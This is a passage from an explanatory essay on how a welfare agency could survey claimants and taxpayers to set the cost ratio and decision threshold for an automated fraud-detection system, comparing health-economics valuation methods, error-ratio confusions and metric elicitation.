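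The usual reply is that a majority that bears little of the harm could outvote a minority that bears most of it. By finding one ineligible claimant, HMRC protected a tiny fraction of a penny per taxpayer, while a wrongful suspension can cost a family its rent. Possible future claimants don't solve this problem, because British non-claimants who expected to claim soon were no better than other non-claimants at predicting claimants' answers. But small losses to millions of people add up, and a taxpayer who considered only their own share would underrate missed fraud. Respondents should therefore judge the total harm of each error, whoever bears it.

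Letting each group value only the error it suffers may not give the right cost ratio, though it might seem fairer. If claimants rate a suspension at 80 out of 100 and taxpayers rate a missed fraud at 20, the ratio isn't necessarily four to one, because the two groups may be using the scale differently. Somebody has to compare both errors, so the agency could ask every group for the full ratio. It could first share an account from people who have had a payment stopped with those who haven't. It should also report each group's answers separately, since how much weight to give each group is a separate decision.

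### Finding the people affected

A representative sample gives a small group little influence on the average. In the first American study, the whole sample's average would be about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), lead researcher Mengchen Dong calls it "a dangerous assumption in policy-making" that average opinion represents everyone with a stake. The simplest remedy is to make claimants a larger share of the sample than they are of the population, as the team did in the other two studies.

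People who have suffered the error are much harder to find than claimants in general. HMRC suspended about 14,400 eligible claimants in a country of about 55 million adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would probably include none of them. But HMRC has their names and addresses. Dong and colleagues recruited people who said they were receiving benefits, which leaves out anyone who was getting nothing because an agency had wrongly turned them down. They also recruited through Prolific, an online panel, which can't reach people without internet access. The Max Planck Society reports that the team is now working with Statistics Denmark to reach vulnerable groups there.

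Some people never learn that an error has affected them. A family whose application a system has flagged may notice only that the money is late. If Philadelphia wrongly puts someone under close supervision and that person commits no crime, the supervision appears to have worked. In a Dutch doctoral thesis by Kersing (2026), a welfare recipient called Ceylan demands access to everything the municipality has on file, so that nothing happens "without our knowledge". An agency that doesn't give such access could still thoroughly check a random sample of flagged claims, tell people about any mistakes it finds and invite them to take the survey. This would miss anyone who never applied because they feared a false accusation. Missed fraud is even harder to connect to a particular person it affected, and most taxpayers can judge it only from a description.

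### Respondents who reject the system

Amsterdam consulted affected people about an algorithm, and they told the city to stop. Smart Check was meant to select which welfare applications the city should investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, more than half of the city's existing investigations found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the algorithm would flag fewer people and choose them better, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection. In autumn 2021 they presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates.

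In March 2022 the council advised the city to drop the project. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, objected to the lack of democratic control over algorithms, and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregularities. It put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The city removed age and some other variables and went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

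The city and the journalists give conflicting accounts of the pilot. The city reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists report that it flagged more applicants than intended, was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones, and was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The alderman in charge ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. That left the decisions to caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis.

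Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and says there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. If the city had asked the council's members how many missed frauds were as bad as one wrongful investigation, some might have refused to answer or given a huge number in protest. A researcher who discards such answers is left with a survey of only the people who accept the system. Taking the protest numbers literally moves the threshold close to 1, which treats an objection to the whole system as an objection only to false positives.

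The part of the council's objection that concerns processing personal data can't affect the threshold, because the processing imposes the same cost on every applicant, whether the decision about them is right or wrong. A general dislike of AI decisions can't affect it either, for the same reason. But both are reasons against having the system, so a survey should first ask whether people want it, with the current process and its mistakes described as the alternative, and then ask about error costs separately.

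The agency should also tell respondents beforehand whether it would act on a "no" to the system. The Technical University of Munich's IEAI (2025) studied another participatory process in Amsterdam and considers clear objectives paramount for matching participants' expectations to what follows. People who oppose the system can still say which error the agency should try harder to avoid if it goes ahead, but the agency shouldn't present their answers as consent.

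## Asking people to value the consequences of an error

An agency can ask respondents to compare the errors directly, or it can ask how bad the consequences of each error are and compute the cost ratio itself. Health economists have long taken the second approach, because they need to know how much worse a stroke is than deafness, and patients don't think in terms of loss functions. Six of their methods might help measure how bad a wrongful two-month suspension of benefits is, though most need adapting and one hardly works.

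### Standard gamble

*The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* describes the medical version, in which a person chooses between living with a chronic condition and taking a treatment that restores normal health with probability p and otherwise kills them immediately. The researcher varies p until the person has no preference. If death is valued at 0 and full health at 1, life with the condition is worth p, so the loss from the condition is 1 − p.

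Death is too extreme a threat for a benefits survey. Few people would accept any risk of it to avoid two months without payments, so almost everyone would give the same answer. Eviction would work better. The agency could ask respondents to imagine that their benefit is about to stop by mistake and that they will get the money back after two months. They could instead take a gamble that keeps the payments going but might lead to eviction. The agency would then ask for the highest risk of eviction they would accept.

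Suppose a respondent says 5%. The suspension is then as bad as a 5% chance of eviction, so it counts as 0.05 evictions. To get a cost ratio, the agency also has to value a missed fraud on the same scale. It could ask the respondent to choose, as a citizen, between losing £1,000 of public money to a fraudulent claim and running some risk that a family loses its home. If the highest risk the respondent would accept is 1%, the cost ratio is 0.05 / 0.01, or five to one, and the decision threshold is 0.83. If the respondent says 2% instead, the ratio drops to 2.5 and the threshold to 0.71. Small probabilities are hard to think about, and here a difference of one percentage point halves the ratio. The calculation also assumes that respondents mind a stranger's eviction as much as their own.

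The standard gamble assumes that people make choices in line with expected utility theory. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, people systematically violate the theory's assumptions, partly because they struggle with probabilities and may dislike risk itself. The standard gamble is best suited to severe outcomes in decisions where risk is unavoidable, such as whether to have surgery.

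### Time trade-off

Time trade-off questions leave out the probabilities. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, respondents imagined living with a form of this bowel disease for ten years and then dying, and said how many of those years they would give up to live the rest in full health. Someone who gives up two years values each year with the disease at (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8 of a healthy year, a loss of 0.2.

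This method hardly works for a two-month suspension, which is too short for people to trade years of life against. It also assumes that harm is proportional to time, but a household with some savings may get through the first month without benefit and fall behind on the rent in the second, so most of the harm comes in the second month. The method would make more sense for an error that lasts, such as wrongly refusing someone a disability benefit for years.

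### Person trade-off

In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people with one problem would be equivalent to a given number with another. The question suggested earlier, about how many underestimates of income are as bad as ten overestimates, was a person trade-off. For the fraud system, the agency could describe two improvements and say it can afford only one. One would spare 100 honest claimants a two-month suspension, and the other would stop N fraudulent claims of £1,000 each. Respondents would then say how large N has to be for the two to be equally good.

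If the answer is 900, then 100 × c_FP = 900 × c_FN, so a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed fraud and the threshold is 0.9. This is the only method here that produces the cost ratio in one step, but it assumes that harm adds up across people. The agency can check this assumption by repeating the question with 10 suspensions. The same person would now answer 90 if their ratio were constant, so an answer of 300 would show that they don't have a single ratio.

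People consider more than harm when they answer these questions. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, had 64 Americans think aloud while answering person trade-off and time trade-off questions. Among those deciding whether to save the lives of healthy people or of people with paraplegia, 68% raised principles such as equality or avoiding discrimination in the person trade-off, compared with 5% in the time trade-off. Participants raised such principles less often when choosing between cures, or between a cure and saving a life.

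An agency might welcome this. If the public thinks it especially unfair for the state to punish an innocent person, a person trade-off can include that unfairness, whereas a standard gamble about one's own home cannot. But the resulting value would already include the unfairness, so giving claimants extra weight later on the same grounds would count it twice.

The question can also upset people or be too hard for them to answer. Damschroder and colleagues excluded two participants who protested, one of whom called the person trade-offs "disgusting" and compared them to being asked which child you love more. Some other participants couldn't give a number without help, so the interviewers suggested 6 billion and narrowed the range from there.

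### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The agency could also ask people the most they would pay to avoid a wrongful suspension, or the least they would accept as compensation for one. Researchers can put such questions to people in difficult circumstances. *Overcoming inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits* (Kontodimopoulos and Niakas, 2006) reports a 78.5% response rate among 606 Greek dialysis patients given a questionnaire with a standard gamble, a time trade-off and two willingness-to-pay questions.

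A missed fraud already has a price in pounds, so a suspension valued in pounds can be compared with it directly. That value depends on whether the survey asks what people would pay to avoid a suspension or what they would accept to put up with one. A claimant with £60 to spare can't offer more than £60 to avoid a suspension, but might want £3,000 to put up with one. If a missed fraud costs £1,000, the first answer gives a ratio of 0.06 and a threshold of 6%, while the second gives a ratio of 3 and a threshold of 75%. The second question, which measures willingness to accept, is fairer because an honest claimant is entitled to the money and shouldn't have to buy it back.

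Both calculations assume that a pound is worth as much to the claimant as to the taxpayer. The agency can rely less on this assumption by asking each person what they would pay to prevent each error, then taking the ratio of the two amounts. One respondent might pay £18 a year in extra tax to prevent a thousand wrongful suspensions and £2 to prevent a thousand missed frauds, while someone much richer might pay £180 and £20. Both value preventing a wrongful suspension nine times as highly as preventing a missed fraud. If the agency averaged the amounts across people before taking the ratio, the richer person would have ten times the influence.

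Willingness to pay is most natural for things people buy or could imagine buying, such as better replies from a chatbot. Few people have thought of an honest decision about their benefits as something to buy.

### The threshold technique

In this method, the researcher fixes a benefit and increases a risk until the respondent no longer thinks the benefit is worth it. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, people imagined having joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A year of treatment would reduce that chance to 20% but could have side effects. Depending on the first answer, the researchers raised or lowered one of the risks, keeping the others fixed, until the respondent changed their answer. The risk level at which the answer changes is the maximum acceptable risk.

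Two such answers give a cost ratio. Suppose a new system would pay claimants four weeks sooner, and a claimant would accept it with up to a 3% risk of a wrongful suspension, or with up to a 12% risk of an overpayment they would have to return. At those limits, each risk is as bad as four weeks' delay, so 0.03 × the cost of a suspension equals 0.12 × the cost of an overpayment, and a suspension is four times as bad. *Parkinson's Patients' Tolerance for Risk and Willingness to Wait for Potential Benefits* (Hauber, Mange and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,740 people with Parkinson's disease about implanted devices. They would accept a much higher risk of depression or anxiety than of a brain bleed for the same benefit, so by the same logic they considered depression or anxiety less bad.

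The two limits apply one at a time. A claimant who would accept a 3% risk of suspension or a 12% risk of overpayment would not accept both together, since the combined harm is twice what the four weeks are worth. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that decision-makers can misread separate limits in this way, and show how to calculate combinations of risks that people would accept. The technique suits errors that could all happen to the same person, but it can't be used to value a missed fraud, which barely harms the claimant.

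### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, and the researcher infers from their choices how much weight they give each attribute. For the fraud system, each option could be a way of checking 1,000 claims, described by how many honest claimants it suspends and how many frauds it misses.

The usual analysis assumes that each option has a utility made up of a systematic part, V, and random noise, and that people choose the option with the higher total. In the common logit version, the probability of choosing A over B is

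P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))).

Suppose the estimated coefficients are −0.09 per wrongful suspension and −0.01 per missed fraud. The cost ratio is −0.09 / −0.01 = 9. An option with 10 wrongful suspensions and 100 missed frauds has V = −0.9 − 1.0 = −1.9. An option with 20 wrongful suspensions and 10 missed frauds has the same V, because the ten extra suspensions offset the ninety fewer missed frauds. Respondents should split evenly between the two. If the second option missed 60 frauds instead of 10, its V would be −2.4, and 62% of respondents should choose the first.

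The coefficients mean little on their own, because choices show only how large a difference in utility is relative to the noise. If respondents were tired and their answers twice as noisy, the same preferences would give coefficients of −0.045 and −0.005, and only 56% would choose the better option in the last example. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows algebraically that a change in the noise multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. That factor cancels when one coefficient is divided by another, so the ratio is still nine.

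The effect of inattention doesn't cancel out of the ratio of two coefficients if the inattention is selective. When respondents skip the column on missed fraud, only that coefficient shrinks, so the ratio with it as the denominator rises. Pooling people with different ratios can also distort the result, because those who answer most consistently have the largest coefficients and pull the estimate towards their own ratio.

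A ratio can be much less certain than the coefficients used to calculate it. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening* criticises studies that report such ratios without confidence intervals. If the standard errors in the example were 0.01 and 0.003 and the two estimates were independent, both coefficients would be clearly different from zero. But the approximate 95% interval for the ratio would run from 3.4 to 14.6, and the threshold could be from 0.77 to 0.94.

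Choosing between options like these is similar to choosing between classifiers, but a choice experiment can also separate the consequences of a suspension, such as weeks without money, rent arrears and an accusation of fraud. It is therefore the most useful of the six methods when an agency could change what a suspension involves, for instance by giving notice first. It requires either many respondents or many choices from each one, and someone has to decide which attributes to include.

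### The disability weights

The strongest evidence that ordinary people can supply stable weights on a large scale comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares the harm done by diseases and injuries. The study gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death). In the 1990s a small group of health professionals set the weights, partly by person trade-off. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) used surveys of the public to set the weights for the 2010 edition.

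The researchers surveyed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 volunteers online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people in different states of health and said which person was healthier. They didn't have to give a number, and the questions worked even with people who had never been to school. The researchers then estimated distances between 220 health states from how much respondents disagreed. If respondents split evenly over two states, the states are equally bad, and the more lopsided the split, the further apart they are.

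That orders the states and gives the distances between them, but it doesn't show where death falls on the scale. Some of the online volunteers therefore also answered a multiple-choice version of the person trade-off, comparing a health programme that prevented 1,000 rapid deaths with one that prevented a larger number of cases of a lifelong illness. If 5,000 cases are as bad as 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 0.2.

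Each survey's results for the paired comparisons correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Since every survey was part of the pool, comparing two separate samples is a better test. The results from the highly educated online volunteers and from the respondents in Tanzania, who had the least schooling, still correlated at 0.89. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden and found correlations between countries of 0.86 to 0.94.

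Individuals were much less reliable than these averages. In *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015), 7,810 people saw the same pair twice in one sitting, and 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% that guessing would have produced. An agency could get a stable average from such answers, but it shouldn't rely much on a single claimant's answer.

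Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that "health" has no clear meaning as a single scale, that nobody had validated the step from choices to ratios, and that the study overstated international agreement. Later surveys support him on the last two points. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, surveyed 37,318 people and found a high correlation with the global weights, yet 55 of 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two. A high correlation can hide differences of this size, but they still change the decision threshold. If one country's ratio is 9 and another's is 4.5, the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.82.

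Some surveys even ranked the conditions differently. *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* found a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the global weights, although the two Indian states surveyed agreed well with each other (0.82). That comparison covered only about a dozen conditions. Before the Indian and Japanese surveys, the Global Burden of Disease team reported in *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability* that its own surveys showed no systematic variation by income or education. It planned to keep global averages for international comparisons in any case, but accepted that national analyses might use local weights. A welfare agency doesn't need to compare its results internationally, so it should use local answers.

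Getting ratios from the answers is the more serious problem. In the European survey, the second programme's number of beneficiaries ranged from 1,500 to 10,000, but going from the lowest to the highest raised the share of people choosing it by only 12 to 19 percentage points. In Japan, about half chose it however severe the illness was. Both teams instead set their scales using the 2010 results, which came from an online survey where 93% of respondents had higher education. So the public could say who was healthier, but had trouble choosing between the programmes, the only question that resembles the judgement an error cost requires.

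Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health (who was healthier) rather than welfare (whose life was worse), and suggested that this may explain some of the agreement. The same loss of health can do more damage to someone's welfare in a country without disability insurance. They also think the focus on health may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20. Losing benefits is entirely a matter of welfare, so people may agree about it less.

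### Consequences that the survey leaves out

In all these methods, people value only what the analyst describes to them. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss didn't mention difficulty in communicating and relating to other people, and the public gave it a weight of 0.033. When Salomon and colleagues added those difficulties, the weight rose to 0.215. For a treated spinal cord injury below the neck, adding incontinence to the description raised the weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Both weights rose more than sixfold, although only the descriptions had changed.

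A large sample doesn't guarantee consistent ratings. *Letter to the editor* (Hampton, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Chinese survey with 468,541 respondents produced a milder rating for complete hearing loss than for severe hearing loss, even though the description of complete loss was clearly worse.

An analyst might describe a wrongful suspension as two months without benefit, followed by full repayment. This description leaves out the humiliation of being treated as a cheat, the dread of the next official letter and the loss of trust in the agency. If respondents judged the suspension, as described, to be 1.5 times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold would be 0.6. If these omissions mattered as much as those in the hearing loss description, the true ratio would be almost ten to one and the threshold about 0.91.

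Respondents may fill some gaps in the survey's description from experience. Claimants can imagine the humiliation without being told, and many taxpayers can't, so a difference between the groups' answers may come from the description and not from their values. The obvious remedy is to have people who have been wrongly suspended list the consequences before anyone writes the survey. *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy, similarly used focus groups to find out which factors patients considered.

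More detail can make a description worse by inviting moral judgement. Salomon and colleagues suspect that their weights for drug use disorders were too high partly because those descriptions, unlike most others, named the cause. The word "fraud" could have the same effect. Missed fraud also has hidden consequences, such as resentment among honest claimants, so an analyst who describes one error vividly and the other as a sum of money influences the ratio.

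### Comparing the methods

*Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann, 2025) tested five methods with 123 people in Germany. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard gamble, the time trade-off and a method based on pairwise choices all scored 2.1 for being too complex, but people were more satisfied with the pairwise choices (3.5, against 3.1 and 3.0). Most participants had a university degree, and more than half of those who started the questionnaire never finished it, so many claimants would probably find the questions harder. The burdens in the table are rough judgements for a survey about suspended benefits.

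| Method | Burden on respondents | Scale obtained | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gamble | High, with small probabilities and an alarming alternative | Cost as a fraction of the worst outcome | People follow expected utility theory |
| Time trade-off | High for a short suspension, moderate for a lasting loss | Cost per year, as a fraction of a healthy year | Harm is proportional to time |
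| Person trade-off | High, and offensive to some | The cost ratio itself | Harm adds up across people |
| Willingness to pay or accept | Low to moderate, but distressing for people with no money | Pounds | A pound is worth the same to everyone compared |
| Threshold technique | Moderate, with a series of similar choices | Highest acceptable risk for a given benefit | Other risks stay fixed |
| Discrete choice experiment | Moderate, with many choices that are each fairly easy | Relative weights in an arbitrary unit | People weigh all the listed attributes, and nothing important is missing |

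## Asking people to choose between error rates

If respondents weigh the errors themselves, the agency doesn't need a complete list of consequences. Respondents have to imagine the consequences, but their answers are direct evidence about the cost ratio.

### Asking for the ratio

The simplest method is to ask how many false positives are as bad as one false negative. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) suggests estimating this number and gives bankruptcy prediction as an example. A false negative there is a failing company that an auditor passes as solvent, which can leave the auditor liable to creditors and shareholders. A false positive makes it harder for a healthy company to borrow. One earlier estimate of the number was about 35, and another was between 10 and 50. At 35, the auditor should flag a company once its probability of insolvency reaches 1/36, or about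 3%. Using 10 or 50 instead only moves that threshold to about 9% or 2%.

Those estimates are mostly of financial losses, but the most famous ratio of errors concerns punishment. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice*, point out that researchers have generally assumed Blackstone was right and that few have checked whether the public agrees.

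Kang and Wu asked 575 Americans to choose a cost ratio for risk assessment in criminal justice, randomly varying the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process. A false positive here is a harmless person whom the tool rates as dangerous. Respondents preferred ratios that produce more false positives than false negatives, which is the opposite of Blackstone's preference, though a high risk score is not a conviction. However, they accepted fewer false positives than existing tools produce, so officials may be setting these tools more harshly than the public would. The seriousness of the offence affected the answers, as it should, but so did respondents' skill with numbers. This is more worrying because that skill has no obvious bearing on how bad an error is. Some of the variation may only reflect how well people understood the question.

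The ratios that respondents chose may also be error ratios, like Berk and Elzarka's, which can't go straight into the formula for the threshold.

### Why an error ratio is not a cost ratio

DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that requiring jurors to be at least 91% certain of guilt before they convict can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. The ratio depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty. Many lawyers have mistakenly derived the 91% threshold from Blackstone's ten to one ratio by calculating 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91.

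Two welfare agencies can weigh errors in the same way and still have very different error ratios. Suppose a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, so both agencies are right to suspend claims with at least a 91% chance of being fraudulent. Each has 1,000 claims with a 95% chance of fraud, so each wrongly suspends 50 people. The first agency's other 4,000 claims have a 1% chance, so it misses 40 frauds, or 0.8 per wrongful suspension. The second agency's other 4,000 claims have a 50% chance, so it misses 2,000 frauds, or 40 per wrongful suspension.

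To convert an error ratio into a cost ratio, one has to know how the probabilities are distributed. The calculation is easy if they are accurate and range evenly from 0 to 1. Let the system suspend every claim whose probability of fraud, p, is at least t. The share of all claims that are wrongful suspensions is then

FP = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − p) dp = (1 − t)² / 2,

and the share that are missed frauds is

FN = ∫₀ᵗ p dp = t² / 2.

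The error ratio is therefore FN / FP = (t / (1 − t))². At the best threshold, t / (1 − t) equals c_FP / c_FN, so the error ratio is the square of the cost ratio. A respondent who would accept ten missed frauds for each wrongful suspension has implied that a suspension is √10, or about 3.2, times as bad as a missed fraud. For 10,000 claims, the two readings of "ten" give very different systems:

| | Ten is the error ratio | Ten is the cost ratio |
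| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost ratio (suspension to missed fraud) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Decision threshold | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 289 | 41 |
| Missed frauds | 2,886 | 4,132 |

If the respondent meant an error ratio and the designer treats it as a cost ratio, the system misses a hundred frauds for each wrongful suspension. Compared with what the respondent wanted, it wrongly suspends about 250 fewer claimants but misses about 1,250 more frauds. That is five more missed frauds for each wrongful suspension avoided, although the respondent thought a wrongful suspension was only 3.2 times as bad as a missed fraud.

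DeKay concluded that people should stop aiming for a particular error ratio. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, called the argument unrefuted 22 years later. People have long confused ratios of utilities with ratios of numbers of people. In 1978 the US Supreme Court described a ten-to-one ratio of utilities as "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption", and DeKay notes that the researchers who proposed it had taken it from Blackstone's remark about numbers of people. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018) treats such remarks by judges as estimates of the costs of the two errors. Legal scholars can't agree on what ten to one means, so survey respondents won't all read it the same way.

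The remedy is to ask about additional errors instead of asking how many missed frauds there should be for every wrongful suspension. A survey could use a person trade-off, such as "How many more frauds would you let through to spare one more honest claimant?" Raising the threshold slightly above t affects only claims with a fraud probability of about t. Of these, a share t are fraudulent and 1 − t are honest, so the system misses t / (1 − t) more frauds for each honest claimant it spares. At the best threshold, this ratio equals the cost ratio, however the probabilities are distributed.

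*Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* has a reservation about describing the cost ratio as an exchange of many errors of one kind for one of the other. A juror decides one case, so the ratio should express how many times worse one mistake would be than the other in that case, and talk of many acquittals distracts from this. The objection is weaker for an agency that sets one threshold for thousands of claims. The agency could ask the question both ways, since a respondent who gives very different answers has probably misunderstood one version.

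### Ranking outcomes

People who can't name a cost ratio may still be able to say which of two outcomes is worse. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* proposes asking them to rank a few typical results, then working out which cost ratios are consistent with the ranking.

An example from Cullerne Bown shows how this works, although he uses it for another purpose. With the same defendants, policy X leads to 385 wrongful convictions and 1,300 wrongful acquittals, and policy Y leads to 101 and 1,572. He writes that the law has no rule for deciding which policy is better, and proposes using a measure from research on search engines. A cost ratio would also settle the choice. Policy Y wrongly convicts 284 fewer people than X and wrongly acquits 272 more, so Y is better for anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is more than 272 / 284, or 0.96, times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

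That makes the choice easy for most people, so their answers reveal little about how they weigh the errors. Someone would choose Y whether they thought the two errors equally bad or a wrongful conviction a hundred times worse. To separate these views, a survey would need a policy Z that, for example, spares 50 more innocent people than Y but frees 400 more guilty ones. A respondent who prefers Y to both X and Z considers a wrongful conviction between 0.96 and 8 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

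Such a range may be all an agency needs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking domain experts for plausible bounds on the cost ratio, and warns against evaluation methods that let a model's own scores determine the ratio. If claimants' answers put the ratio between four and nine, the threshold is between 0.8 and 0.9. The system can then suspend claims above 0.9 and pay those below 0.8, leaving only the claims in between, which the agency could give to caseworkers.

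### Metric elicitation

Metric elicitation narrows the range of possible error costs by choosing each pair of classifiers to compare based on earlier answers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, developed it for practitioners, such as a doctor who knows the consequences of a misdiagnosis but can't put numbers on them. An agency could also use it with claimants.

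It starts with a model that estimates the probability of fraud for each claim. Every threshold turns this model into a different classifier, with its own numbers of wrongful suspensions and missed frauds. For each cost ratio exactly one threshold is best, so finding a person's favourite threshold also finds their cost ratio. The person never sees a threshold, only the errors. With evenly distributed probabilities, 1,000 claims would give these options:

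| Threshold | Wrongful suspensions | Missed frauds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 31 | 281 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 |

The first round has four questions, each comparing one row with the next. A respondent who considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed fraud has an ideal threshold of 0.9. If each suspension counts as nine and each missed fraud as one, the rows' weighted totals are about 4,500, 2,560, 1,250, 560 and 500, so this person prefers the later row every time. These answers imply that the ideal threshold is above 0.5, so the algorithm discards everything below that.

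The second round divides the range from 0.5 to 1 into quarters and asks four more questions. The respondent prefers 0.875 to both of its neighbours, which leaves the range from 0.75 to 1. Each round halves the range. After five rounds and 20 questions, the range is 0.89 to 0.92, and the algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.906. That implies a cost ratio of 9.7, which is close enough to nine for most purposes.

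Halving the range again takes only four more questions, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. In tests with simulated respondents whose weights they knew, the algorithm recovered each weight to within about 0.01. Another advantage is that respondents see only options the system can deliver, whereas a discrete choice experiment can include combinations of errors that no available model could achieve.

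### What the search assumes

The search relies on the respondent's satisfaction rising to a single peak as the threshold increases and then falling. This holds if the respondent has a constant cost ratio. Hiranandani and colleagues also cover some more complicated preferences, including the measure that Cullerne Bown favours, by searching for the worst classifier as well as the best. But every version assumes that respondents care only about the numbers of errors. The method can't express the preference of a claimant who also cares about who gets suspended, for example whether the errors fall mostly on disabled people.

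The model's probabilities must also be accurate, and enough claims must have probabilities near the respondent's ideal threshold. If hardly any claims are between 0.8 and 0.95, every threshold in that range makes nearly the same errors, and the respondent's choices can't tell a ratio of four from a ratio of nineteen. (The agency would lose little by choosing wrongly, at least until it used the same ratio on a different set of claims.)

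Hiranandani and colleagues' most doubtful assumption is that respondents answer wrongly only when two classifiers are almost equally good by the respondents' own standards. Even if that is true, these mistakes limit how precisely the threshold can be set, because the total cost changes little near its minimum. At a threshold of 0.8, the example system makes 20 wrongful suspensions and misses 320 frauds, and at 0.9 it makes 5 and misses 405. For the respondent with a nine-to-one ratio, those options cost 500 and 450, a 10% difference that is easy to overlook. The possible error in the threshold grows with the square root of the difference that respondents can overlook, so someone who became four times better at telling options apart would halve that error.

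A simple mistake does more damage, because the algorithm never returns to thresholds it has discarded. Suppose the same respondent misreads the third question and chooses 125 wrongful suspensions and 125 missed frauds over 31 wrongful suspensions and 281 missed frauds. The algorithm then discards every threshold above 0.75. Even if every later answer is correct, it ends with a threshold of 0.73 and a cost ratio below three. An agency that used this method with the public should repeat a few early questions before discarding anything.

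### The first trial with people

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) were the first to try the method on real respondents. They fitted a model to half of a standard 699-case breast cancer dataset and used the other half to calculate its errors at different thresholds. Ten people then compared classifiers over a video call. Each classifier appeared as a flow chart and a bar chart, with numbers out of 100 patients, and participants clicked on the classifier they would prefer their doctor to use.

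The results were weights on true negatives, which are correct all-clears. Since the two weights add up to one, this weight is also the cost of a false alarm and the best decision threshold. It ranged from 0.031 to 0.359. At the low end, missing a cancer is 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and at the high end it is only 1.8 times as bad. Six of the ten participants were between 0.125 and 0.141, which corresponds to ratios of about six or seven to one. (How to combine such different answers is a separate problem.)

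The extreme ratios are less precise than they look. The search stopped when the remaining range was about 0.03 wide, so a weight of 0.031 could really be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.047, and the ratio anywhere from 20 to 63. A search that halved the range of ratios instead of thresholds would better suit people who think one error is far worse than the other.

Ali and colleagues checked the weights by asking 15 more questions about random pairs of classifiers. The weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, averaging about 91%. The researchers consider this promising, but point out that they had nothing to compare it with.

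A rough calculation suggests that the check was too easy. If probabilities are evenly distributed, two consistent people choose differently only when the midpoint between the two thresholds on offer falls between their ideal thresholds. For random pairs of thresholds, the participants with ratios of 31 and 1.8 would agree about 74% of the time. For the respondent whose slip reduced a ratio of nine to less than three, the wrong ratio would still match about 88% of choices, and four of the ten participants scored 87%. The scores are evidence against equal costs, which would match the choices of someone with a weight of 0.13 only a little more than half the time. But a good test of the ratio would use pairs close to the person's estimated ideal threshold, where a wrong weight would predict the wrong choices.

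The best argument for the method came from interviews afterwards. All ten participants knew which error they thought was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier. So people who are asked directly for a ratio may not have one in mind, even though their choices imply one.

The participants also had complaints that any agency should take seriously. They wanted to see rates, such as the percentage of cancers detected, as well as counts, and a description of how each error would affect a patient financially and emotionally. After a few rounds they mostly ignored the bar charts. All ten were between 25 and 28 and had degrees, so they were probably more comfortable with charts and percentages than most welfare claimants would be.

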